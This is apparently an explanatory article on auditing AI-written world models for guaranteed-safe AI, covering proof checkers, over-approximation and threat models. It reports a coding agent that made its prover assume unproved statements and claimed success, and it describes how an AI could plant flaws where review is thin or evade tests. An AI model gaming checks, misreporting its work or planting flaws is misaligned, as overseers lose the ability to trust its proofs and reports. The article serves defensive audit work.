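# Auditing AI-generated world models for mistakes and planted flaws

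## What a world model is and how it can be wrong

A world model is a mathematical description or program that can be used to predict how some part of the world may change after an action. A flight simulator contains one, and the rules of chess are a complete world model of the game. Engineers have long written world models by hand for uses such as aircraft controllers. AI systems can now also write them or learn them from data.

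Some researchers hope to use world models to make AI systems safe. Before a system may act, someone proves mathematically that nothing it does can lead to a forbidden outcome within the model. Any harm would happen in the world, though, so the safety guarantee is only as reliable as the model. If an AI system produced the model, an auditor has to look for both honest mistakes and gaps that the AI system left on purpose.

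### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the plan and gave it its usual form. A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The world model gives the possible consequences of each action. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

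Without a world model, a proof can only cover an AI system's inputs and outputs. It could show, for example, that a dam controller never sends two contradictory commands. But the harm occurs outside the system, when a command affects the houses in the valley, and proving anything about that requires a world model that describes the valley.

The paper's appendix defines a world model as a function *m* that takes a state of the world *s* and an action *a*, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next (the next state and whatever the AI system observes). A single distribution would be enough if the odds of everything were known. Often, though, only the range of possible outcomes is known and not their odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the set of distributions represents it. Nobody can model human beings both accurately and legibly, so Dalrymple and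 colleagues suggest listing a class of possible behaviours and making the verifier check the specification against every one of them.

The specification then takes a policy (the rule the AI system uses to pick its actions) and a model, and gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no one drowns. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a range people have agreed on.

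The specification can therefore only use the world model's vocabulary, which matters a good deal for auditors. If the model has a variable for the water level but none for the people camping below the dam, no specification based on it can protect the campers.

### A proof about a reservoir

An invented example shows where such a proof can go wrong. A reservoir has a surface of 1 square kilometre, and the crest of its dam stands at 10 m. A gate in the dam releases 120 cubic metres of water a second. Storms last 3 hours and add up to 300 cubic metres of water a second in the dry season and up to 400 in the wet season. A controller decides how high to keep the water between storms. The farmers want it high, but the safety specification requires that the water level never exceed 10 m, even during a storm. An AI system has written the world model, which is about a page of code.

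The sums need one conversion. A flow of 1 cubic metre a second brings 3,600 cubic metres in an hour. Spread over a square kilometre, that makes a layer 0.0036 m deep. So the worst dry-season storm, with the gate open throughout, raises the water by

(300 − 120) × 3 × 0.0036 = 1.94 m

and the worst wet-season storm raises it by

(400 − 120) × 3 × 0.0036 = 3.02 m.

The controller therefore holds the water at 8.0 m in the dry season and at 6.9 m in the wet. The peaks come to 9.94 m and 9.92 m, both below the crest. Weaker or shorter storms raise the water less, so these two cases cover all the others, and that is the whole proof. (The example leaves out sloping banks, evaporation and a second storm on the heels of the first.)

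Now for the gate. In the model it opens the moment the storm begins. The real gate is a heavy old thing that takes 2 hours to open and lets nothing through until then. Call this flaw A. The storm still brings 300 cubic metres a second for 3 hours, but the gate releases water only in the last of them:

(300 × 3 − 120 × 1) × 0.0036 = 2.81 m

Starting at 8.0 m, the water goes over the dam's crest after an hour and 51 minutes, before the gate has opened. If the dam were tall enough, the water would reach 10.81 m.

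Every step of the proof is correct, including the subtraction and the claim that two cases cover all the rest. A verifier would pass the proof on every check, because the real gate is not part of its input.

### What proof checkers check

For anything bigger than a toy reservoir, people write models and proofs in a formal language. Lean, a popular one, is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof by fixed rules, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust whoever found it. This is useful when an AI system found the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of human-written code.

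However, the kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its author meant. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, lists 80 faults in reference specifications, which were supposed to be right. One specification shifts letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decrypting a text instead of encrypting it. Another picks the smallest prime number instead of the largest. Misformalisation is the usual word for a formal statement that is well formed but does not express what its author meant.

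In a larger case, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. SPARK's prover established all 49,280 statements it had to prove, but the software still had defects. In one component, the agents had swapped two fields used to derive an encryption key. When the software connected to OpenSSH, an independent program, the opening handshake worked but the first encrypted packet came out wrong. Nobody had specified the order of the fields as something to prove, so the proofs didn't cover it. In another component, a routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones.

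The big number makes the proofs look a little better than they were, since for most of the components they covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows. But Philipp also had an advantage that the reservoir's auditor lacks. Security protocols have published standards, with test values and rival implementations to compare against, while the auditor can check the model of the gate only against the gate itself.

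*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes the situation as a relocation of error. Once a program reproduces its declared rules exactly, planning with it adds no error of its own. Any remaining error is in the declared rules or in perception, the step that turns sensor readings into the program's symbols. Flaw A is an error in a declared rule, "The gate opens at once," which the code implements correctly.

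### Models that allow too much

A model need not be accurate for a safety proof to carry over to the world. It needs to leave nothing out. Write *R*(*s*, *a*) for the set of next states that the world can really produce from state *s* after action *a*, and *M*(*s*, *a*) for the set that the model allows. The model is an over-approximation if

*R*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *M*(*s*, *a*)

for every state and action that can come up. Every real course of events is then also a course of events in the model, step by step from the start. A proof that none of the model's courses of events ends badly has covered all the real ones, along with some that could never happen.

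Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe system, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate it conservatively. For models that are coarser than the world, they use a version of this requirement called sound abstraction. Suppose the world runs for one step and the result is translated into the model's vocabulary. Every result this could produce must be among those the model allows when the starting state is translated first and the model then runs for one step.

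In the reservoir example, a cautious modeller might let the gate take anywhere from zero to three hours to open. The gate always takes two hours, so the model is wrong, but it is safe because its range includes the true value. In the model's worst case, the gate does nothing for the entire storm and the level rises by 3.24 m. The controller therefore has to hold 6.7 m in the dry season instead of 8.0 m, and the farmers lose 1.3 million cubic metres of storage. A modeller who keeps adding possibilities ends up with a model in which anything may happen. Such a model over-approximates every possible world but supports no useful proof about any of them.

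A model that allows too much can still be used to check specifications of the form "this never happens", but not those of the form "this can be done". For example, it might include a way to fill the reservoir by June that is impossible on the real river.

Even if nobody can be sure that a model leaves nothing out, a proof based on it can be adjusted for the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if this chance is at most ε in each time step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a reservoir model that moves in hourly steps and has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in each, the guaranteed probability falls to about 42% over a year. So even a fairly good model can provide only a weak guarantee. The formula also doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding ε.

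### Written and learned models

The reservoir model is a written model, meaning code or logic that a person can read. An AI system can generate such a model from a plain-language description in one go. The model will usually run, but it may not be the right one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 135 AI-written models of simple games, 134 passed the mechanical checks but only 28 exactly matched the reference model.

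A learned model's content is in the weights of a neural network trained on recordings of what happened after what, rather than in code that someone can read. Dreamer and Genie, which predict how a game or a scene will continue, are examples. If a network learned the reservoir from ten years of gauge readings, its weights might well encode the gate's two-hour delay, but not under a label such as "gate delay".

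A learned model can predict very well and still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against treating good prediction as evidence of safety, since errors anywhere from the sensors to the planner can lead to unsafe decisions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds a reason about causation: a network may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but that correlation does not establish how the risk changes when visibility gets worse and everything else stays the same, which is what an engineer needs to know. Accuracy scores are also averages, and a storm big enough to threaten a dam contributes only a few hours to ten years of data, so a model can predict such storms badly and still score well.

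The two kinds can be combined. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use. Whether the verifier's proof holds in the world then depends on how closely the abstraction matches the predictive model and how closely that model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked:

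| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design of the AI system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human domain experts have fully audited |
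| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | Nothing; the safety specification covers all possible worlds |

A learned model such as Dreamer or Genie starts at level 1, while an AI-written model can reach level 3 through an audit. Dalrymple and colleagues place AI-written programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people have audited them, so the same code can move up the scale unchanged. However, the definition of level 3 doesn't specify what the experts must do for an audit to count as full.

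Level 4 would require immense computing power, and physical laws alone do not answer questions such as whether a molecule is poisonous. One system can combine several levels, with strict models for its own sensors and looser ones for the people around it.

### Mistakes and planted flaws

The reservoir model has a second flaw, flaw B. A gauge upstream measures the river, and the code has to do something when the gauge is offline. This is what it does:

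```
def max_inflow(season, gauge_online):
    if gauge_online and season == "wet":
        return 400
    return 300
```

The function is correct in both seasons while the gauge is working, but it returns the dry-season limit all year when the gauge is offline. The controller, which relies on the same model, then lets the water rise to 8.0 m in the wet season. This is safe in the model, where no storm can bring more than 300 cubic metres a second and the water peaks at 9.94 m. But a real wet-season storm can bring 400, which would raise the water by 3.02 m to 11.02 m.

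| Case | Water held at | Worst real inflow (m³/s) | Hours of release | Peak in the model | Peak in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry season, no flaw | 8.0 m | 300 | 3 | 9.94 m | 9.94 m |
| Wet season, no flaw | 6.9 m | 400 | 3 | 9.92 m | 9.92 m |
| Flaw A, dry season | 8.0 m | 300 | 1 | 9.94 m | 10.81 m |
| Flaw B, wet season, gauge offline | 8.0 m | 400 | 3 | 9.94 m | 11.02 m |

Flaw A is there in every storm. Flaw B needs a trigger condition, meaning the circumstances in which a flaw changes the model's predictions: here, a wet season with the gauge offline for long enough that the water climbs to 8.0 m. Years of ordinary operation might never produce it. (Then again, storms are just the thing to knock out a gauge.)

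A mistake is a flaw that nobody intended, and a planted flaw is one that a person or an AI system put into the model, or left in it, on purpose. An AI system that noticed the missing wet-season case in flaw B and kept quiet about it has therefore planted the flaw, even if it didn't write the code. A tired programmer could easily have written those four lines by mistake, using 300 as the fallback value without thinking about the season. An AI system that wanted the dam to fail one day could have written exactly the same lines, so reading them can't show whether anyone intended the flaw.

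The distinction still matters because it changes where the auditor should look. Mistakes turn up where the work was difficult or dull. Someone who plants a flaw can put it where review is thinnest, and may also be able to trigger it, for instance by cutting the cable to the gauge. In that case, (1 − ε)ⁿ is no longer reassuring, because that person can choose when to trigger a flaw that would come up by chance in only one hour out of 10,000.

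Some cases fall between honest mistakes and planted flaws. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove certain statements inserted an instruction that made the prover assume them, and then reported success. Human review caught this and Philipp forbade it, but the agent then excluded code from proof in many places. This is hard to call an honest mistake, but trying to get the check to pass explains it well enough without assuming a plot against the software. The effect for the auditor is much the same either way. The model has a gap that was reported not to exist, and finding one such gap is a reason to trust the rest of the model less.

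### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, runs the best-funded programme to build tools for this kind of work among those that have published detailed plans. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), aimed for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within limits that a checked proof supports. AI assistants would help to write the world models under the supervision of domain experts. Because everything else would depend on those models, Dalrymple held that teams of humans must audit them, and that the modelling language must therefore be one that humans can read.

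The programme has since changed course. ARIA had planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for machine-learning work (archived call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page), but it dropped the award in November 2025, just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to fund would probably arrive anyway.

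Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, confirms in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million has gone to tooling instead. Ammann gives as a second reason for the change of plan that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA has also narrowed the applications. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and has cancelled a planned second call for applications in physical systems, such as a reservoir. The theory teams still have the wider task, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes as finding ways to model many domains formally and to over-approximate them soundly.

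The new thesis gives auditing more prominence than the 2024 version, which listed "auditing and editing scientific models" among many jobs for the user interface. Ammann makes the human auditing of specifications and assumptions a separate research topic, within a funded area on how people and AI systems can work together. The argument is that as AI systems take over writing proofs and small kernels take over checking them, a greater share of what people must still take on trust lies in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

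All the tooling money had been allocated by May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. According to Ammann, one of the programme's open questions is how much of the work AI agents can usefully do, which depends on how aligned and reliable they turn out to be.

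## Stating what the audit must establish

Every world model leaves out most of the world, so an auditor can show at most that a model is good enough for a particular use. The audit therefore starts with a written statement of what the model is for, which of its predictions matter, how much error in them is acceptable, and who might want them to be wrong.

In this example, an AI system has written the model of how a self-driving delivery van moves and brakes. The van's sensors detect obstacles up to 40 m ahead, and the safety specification requires that the van never hit a stationary obstacle.

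### The intended use

The auditor has to know which roads the van will use, in what weather and with what loads. The University of York's SACE guidance for autonomous systems covers what the system can do first, then the domain and scenarios it will operate in, and then the hazards. This order makes sense because black ice, for example, is a hazard only if the van operates in winter.

A limit such as "dry roads only" is useful only if the van can tell when a road is wet. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) applies this rule more generally to the assumptions behind safety conclusions, such as those about operating conditions. When current evidence stops supporting an assumption, the system should gather more information or hold back. But the sensors would miss some changes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers could get used to autonomous vehicles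 and start driving more aggressively around them, which would make a million safe test miles a poor guide to the safety of later driving.

The auditor can work backwards from the specification to the predictions it depends on, which for the van are speed, braking and the distance to the obstacle. The model's estimate of the arrival time can be far off without affecting the proof. The chain of dependencies can be long, since braking depends on friction, which depends on the tyres and the road. The predictions also depend on sensors outside the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that sensor noise and changed conditions carry over into symbolic world models, so nobody should treat such a model as the truth. If the sensors place an obstacle 10 m too far away, the van could brake too late even with a perfect braking formula.

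The statement should also name the version of the model it covers, because a model that keeps learning after the audit is no longer the one the auditor examined. Yu lists feedback and update as the last of six stages in a world model's life.

### The dangerous direction

A van travelling at *v* metres a second that slows by *a* metres a second every second needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. To stop within 40 m, it can drive at up to √(80*a*). The controller takes *a* from the model. Suppose the real value is 5.0:

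| Braking in the model (m/s²) | Speed the controller allows | Real stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 25.6 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| 5.0 | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40.0 m | Stops just in time |
| 7.2 | 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 57.6 m | Hits the obstacle at 48 km/h |

The model with 3.2 overstates the danger, so its proof still holds in the world, but the van drives a fifth slower than it could. The model with 7.2 understates the danger, and its proof, though equally correct, does not hold there. A fidelity score that ignored the direction of the errors would rate the two models about the same, because the errors are similar in size (1.8 and 2.2).

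The dangerous direction of error depends on the specification. Suppose the specification also requires that a lorry behind the van always have room to stop. The danger is then that the van brakes harder than predicted, which makes 3.2 the unsafe prediction. No single number is safe for both requirements, but a range from 3.2 to 7.2 is, provided the verifier checks each requirement against the end of the range that is worse for it. An auditor should therefore record the dangerous direction separately for each prediction and each requirement.

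The tolerable error depends on the safety margin. If the model has the correct braking value of 5.0 but the controller never exceeds 18 m/s, the van needs braking of only 18²/80 = 4.05 to stop in time. Real braking can then fall short of the prediction by up to 0.95 without the van hitting an obstacle, and it can exceed the prediction by any amount without causing such a collision.

### How often the model may be wrong

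Even a generous margin won't cover the occasional patch of oil, so someone has to decide how rare such surprises must be. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to do this by setting the acceptable risk, for instance as the number of accidents of a given severity per year. The auditor then has to convert that figure into an error rate for the model, using their (1 − ε)ⁿ bound.

Call the model wrong in a time step if the world does something in that step that the model does not allow. If the chance of this is at most ε, the model gets through one step with probability at least 1 − ε, through two with at least (1 − ε)², and so on. For a journey of 1,000 steps:

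- ε = 0.001 gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%
- ε = 0.000001 gives 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%

When the total risk of failure on a journey is small, it is roughly *n* times ε, where *n* is the number of steps and ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each step. If journeys have 1,000 steps and one failure in 1,000 journeys is acceptable, the model may be wrong in about one step in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε holds at each step whatever has happened before. Suppose a model makes exactly one error in every 1,000-step journey, at a random step. The chance of an error at any given step is 0.001, but every journey contains one, so the chance of an error-free journey is zero, not the 37% the formula gives. An auditor who knows only the overall error rate at each step must add the risks, which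 guarantees an error-free journey with probability at least 1 − *n*ε. If ε is one in a million, this is still 99.9% for 1,000 steps, so the distinction matters most for models with high error rates.

The error rate must also hold in the situations the controller creates. A rate measured on cautious human drivers may not hold for a planner that steers toward the model's errors.

In other respects the formula is too pessimistic. It counts every error as a violation, although most would be harmless. It also treats errors at each step as independent, whereas a wrong braking constant is either present from the start or absent throughout. If the chance of such a permanent flaw is at most δ, and ε covers only temporary errors, the guarantee becomes (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ. With δ at 1% and ε at one in a million, that is 98.9% over 1,000 steps. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility of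 a permanent flaw, which an audit of the model can reduce.

Ammann has suggested proving safety only for short periods and renewing the proof each time. This keeps *n* small, but the periods still add up to a year. The total risk falls only if someone finds and corrects the model's errors along the way.

### Whether the world can be modelled formally

Some critics think no audit could justify a small ε where it matters most. Andrew Dickson objects that proofs need complete symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a proof would require measuring the starting conditions in unattainable detail.

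Dickson uses the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars to illustrate what proofs can do. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, so four-fifths would remain if the software were perfect. Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

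Ammann replies that a guarantee needs only an over-approximation, not a precise simulation. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Like most cautious tests, this one would also rule out some useful things, in this case some gene therapies.

That answers the demand for precision well, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which a model of viral entry leaves out. The over-approximation is only as complete as the list of routes, and no proof can show that the list is complete.

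Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, avoids the problem by proving less. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may make, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This seems much more feasible because the board, not the proof, has to judge which sequences are safe. An auditor who cares about pandemics would therefore have to check the board's list.

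Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't make the beliefs more accurate. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate models are possible. But such a system's model might be stored in weights that nobody can read, and the system would need only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

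They also cite bridges. In the 1870s, before engineers had better theory, a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade. Engineers later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade without a complete theory of steel. Dickson considers such figures estimates, not guarantees. But the two sides are closer than they sound, since a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ also depends on an estimate of ε.

The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the plan and was not convinced. Hatfield-Dodds argues that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they claim the method is feasible, but about general AI systems when they claim the world needs it. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks useful over-approximations of anything non-trivial are unachievable, and asks why anyone with a real guarantee would also want to monitor the system.

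Ammann concedes much of the complaint about domains. The method does not suit chatbots or anything else that depends on what individual people do, but it could suit power grids and supply chains. The point about monitoring is weaker, because a runtime monitor (a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens during use) can give warning when the model behind the guarantee is wrong.

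Hatfield-Dodds also wanted to see a demonstration, which ARIA's second call for physical applications might have produced had it not been cancelled. Omohundro expected AI to make formal methods take far less work, and AI systems have become very good at proofs, but the critics mainly doubted the world models. An auditor should conclude from this dispute that it is sometimes right to answer a request by saying that no audit could support the specification.

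### Who might want the model to be wrong

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. An auditor also needs a threat model, meaning a statement of who might want the audit to fail and what they could do.

A careless author makes mistakes without regard to their consequences, so they are fairly easy to find by random sampling. If 20 lines of a 1,000-line model are faulty, a check of 100 random lines has only about a 12% chance of missing them all. The author's comments and tests may be wrong, but they are honest attempts to help.

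The same check is nearly useless if the author has a motive to mislead. An AI system that plants one bad line and writes the other 999 correctly will escape detection nine times in ten. The auditor also has reason to distrust the comments and tests, because the same author wrote them. More testing may not help either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can plant a backdoor in a machine-learned system that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well during it. The auditor therefore has to search for the worst case, rather than measure the average as they could with a careless author.

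Tampering in the supply chain can introduce flaws even when the author is honest and careful. Someone might alter the training data, a library of physical constants, the compiler or the finished file. The source code may then be faultless even though the van runs something different. The auditor must trace each component's origin and check that the file in the van is the one that passed the audit, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints.

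How much an auditor can establish against any of these depends on access:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Compare predictions with the world | A flaw with a rare trigger condition |
| Source code | Read the rules and run mechanical checks | A clear rule that is false of the world |
| Weights | Examine a learned model from the inside | Knowledge in a form nobody can interpret |
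| Training data | Look for missing conditions and altered records | Accurate records that someone chose selectively |
| Generation records (prompts, drafts, test runs) | See when a rule changed and which checks failed | Reasons that the author never wrote down |

Generation records can be very useful, though they are easy to overlook. In Philipp's SPARK project, an agent made the prover assume what it could not prove, and an auditor with a log of the agent's edits could have seen the assumption being added. An auditor who can only send queries to a model should not promise that it is free of planted flaws.

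### A predictor with no motive to mislead

The auditor's job would be much easier if the AI author had no reason to deceive anyone. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a system can be trained. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects those answers will have, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

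In their account, AI systems pick up unwanted goals by imitating people and by receiving rewards for the effects of their outputs. To prevent imitation, software would label the training data, changing "The van stops in 30 m" to "The maker's brochure stated that the van stops in 30 m", which is true even if the van takes longer to stop. The Predictor would then judge whether the van really stops in 30 m, treating that as one possible explanation for the brochure's claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts from the start.

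To remove the rewards, the Predictor would be trained toward a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from the starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. Nothing that happened after the Predictor's release could influence its training, or even the choice between two versions of it. The Predictor could forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training would never reward it for causing one outcome over another.

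Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set threshold, even behind a guardrail that withholds answers the Predictor itself rates as risky. They group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far they are from the target, and prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

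Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly passes 100 risky messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

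The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the result depends on *C* and *R*. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but not certify it. They call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Independence would be a poor assumption, because a single misconception, such as the belief that slow persuasion does no harm, could cause all 10,000 errors at once.

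World models pose a more basic difficulty, because one wrong number in the van's model is enough to make every proof about its braking worthless, without any coordination. By the same arithmetic, 1 in 100 Predictors gets that number wrong. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and they exclude honest mistakes. So even if they are right, an auditor would still have to look for mistakes, but could treat the AI author as careless at worst.

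It would not rule out tampering, because the argument holds only if nobody has rigged the data. The labels offer some protection against false claims, since a planted claim is only evidence that somebody made it. But world models learn largely from measurements, which are recorded as facts, so a forged brake test would be recorded as fact too.

An auditor also cannot rely on the argument today. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve, but they have not completed an algorithm for it and leave empirical validation to future work. They also acknowledge that a Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. Today's AI authors mostly learn by the methods the design is meant to replace, so an auditor should assume that the author could have a motive.

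### From claim to evidence

The auditor can record all this in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Safety standards often require one, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an argument as the reason the evidence is enough for the claim, and adds that the case must also address "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

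For the van, one claim might be that it always brakes at 4.05 m/s² or better on dry roads. The evidence is 500 brake tests, the worst of which measured 4.6 m/s². The argument also depends on a further claim, that the tests represent real use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) attaches the same kind of side-claim to a test of an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous AI system. A defeater would be that all 500 brake tests used new tyres.

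The auditor needs to know which claims worn tyres would affect. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a world model that a computer can check and that represents causes explicitly, along with uncertainty and the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The paper illustrates it with hazard analysis for autonomous driving. With such a model, the auditor could trace the effect of tyre wear through friction, braking and stopping distance to the speed limit, and find every claim that needs rechecking.

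A shared model could also keep the simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case consistent. Zou points out that each may otherwise encode different limits for the system, so the same road could count as dry enough in one and too wet in another. A mistake in the shared model, however, would affect all three.

The example argument in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* rests partly on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". An auditor of an AI-written model should treat this assumption as a claim that needs its own evidence. If the AI left tyre wear out of the model, by mistake or on purpose, checking the variables in the model will not reveal the omission.

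## Running mechanical checks on a written model

A mechanical check is an automatic test of whether a model runs and is consistent. It doesn't test whether the model matches the world, so it needs no expert and very few resources. An auditor should run these checks first, because a model that fails one is not yet worth an expert's time.

### Inputs, probabilities and reachable states

The auditor starts by running the model on every kind of input it should accept, and on some it should refuse. The reservoir code compares the season with the word "wet", so anyone who types "Wet" gets the dry-season limit and no error message. If the programmer replaces the free text with a fixed list of two seasons, the computer will reject the typo.

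If the model uses probabilities, those for the possible outcomes of each action must add up to one. Suppose a weather model gives tomorrow a 0.90 chance of no storm, 0.08 of an ordinary storm and 0.01 of a severe one. A verifier that adds up the bad outcomes will report a 1% risk of a severe storm, but the risk would be 2% if the missing 0.01 belongs there too, as it might. Checking the sum catches this error, but it doesn't catch wrong probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01 when severe storms actually come one day in twenty.

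Next, a program starts from the model's initial state, tries every action and lists the states it can reach. This can reveal states that have no next state. For example, if the model doesn't define what follows when a storm arrives while the gauge is offline, events in the model stop there and no flood can follow. A proof about everything that happens next then holds only because nothing happens next in the model, even though the real river would keep rising.

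The auditor should also check that disasters can happen in the model. A good controller makes floods unreachable, so the test needs a reckless one, such as a controller that keeps the water at 9.9 m, which should cause floods easily. If it never does, floods can't happen in the model, and the safety proof doesn't show that the good controller prevents them.

### Contradictory assumptions

Suppose an AI system writes these two rules into a river model:

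1. During a storm, at least 200 cubic metres of water a second flow in.
2. The inflow never exceeds 150 cubic metres a second.

A model might state that a dam's inflow is at least 200 in a storm and also that it is always at most 150, perhaps because the second rule came from a table of ordinary days. Assuming that the dam fails in a storm then leads to a contradiction, since the inflow would have to be both at least 200 and at most 150. This is a valid proof that the dam holds, but assuming that it holds leads to the same contradiction, which proves that it fails. Any claim can be proved from contradictory assumptions, and logicians call such a proof vacuous.

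A contradiction can be much harder to see than one between two adjacent lines. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in a competition problem about an endlessly repeating word. The problem calls *N* the word's smallest period, meaning the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged. The formal version assumed that no whole number below *N* was a period. But zero is below *N*, and a shift of zero leaves any word unchanged. The assumption was false for every word, so an AI prover could "solve" a hard problem in a few lines without proving anything about words.

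A simple test is to have the verifier try to prove something absurd from the model's assumptions, such as 1 = 2. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses this test on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code. The paper notes that a failed attempt does not show that the assumptions are consistent, since the verifier may just have missed the proof.

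A concrete example is better evidence of consistency if it meets all the assumptions at once, such as one particular storm with every number filled in. But it covers only that case. A model can be consistent in the dry season but not in the wet season, so the auditor needs an example for each combination of conditions that matters.

A single rule can also be vacuous in a consistent model. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example of "every request is acknowledged," which holds in any system that never makes a request. Suppose the reservoir's safety specification also required a siren to sound whenever the water passes 9.95 m. The water in the model peaks at 9.94 m, so the rule holds even if there is no siren. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check that replaces the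 rule with the claim that its condition never occurs. If that claim passes, the original rule is vacuous.

### Proof that nothing can satisfy a specification

When a prover fails, the fault may lie in the prover or in the statement. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents settle the question with a proof. It tests agents on writing and verifying software in Lean, across 43 collections of code adapted from real projects. Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can also prove that no implementation satisfies it, and the kernel checks this proof like any other.

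Vero accepts three kinds of negative evidence:

- The reference code breaks at least one of its specifications.
- No implementation can satisfy a given specification.
- No implementation can satisfy a given set of specifications together, although each is satisfiable alone.

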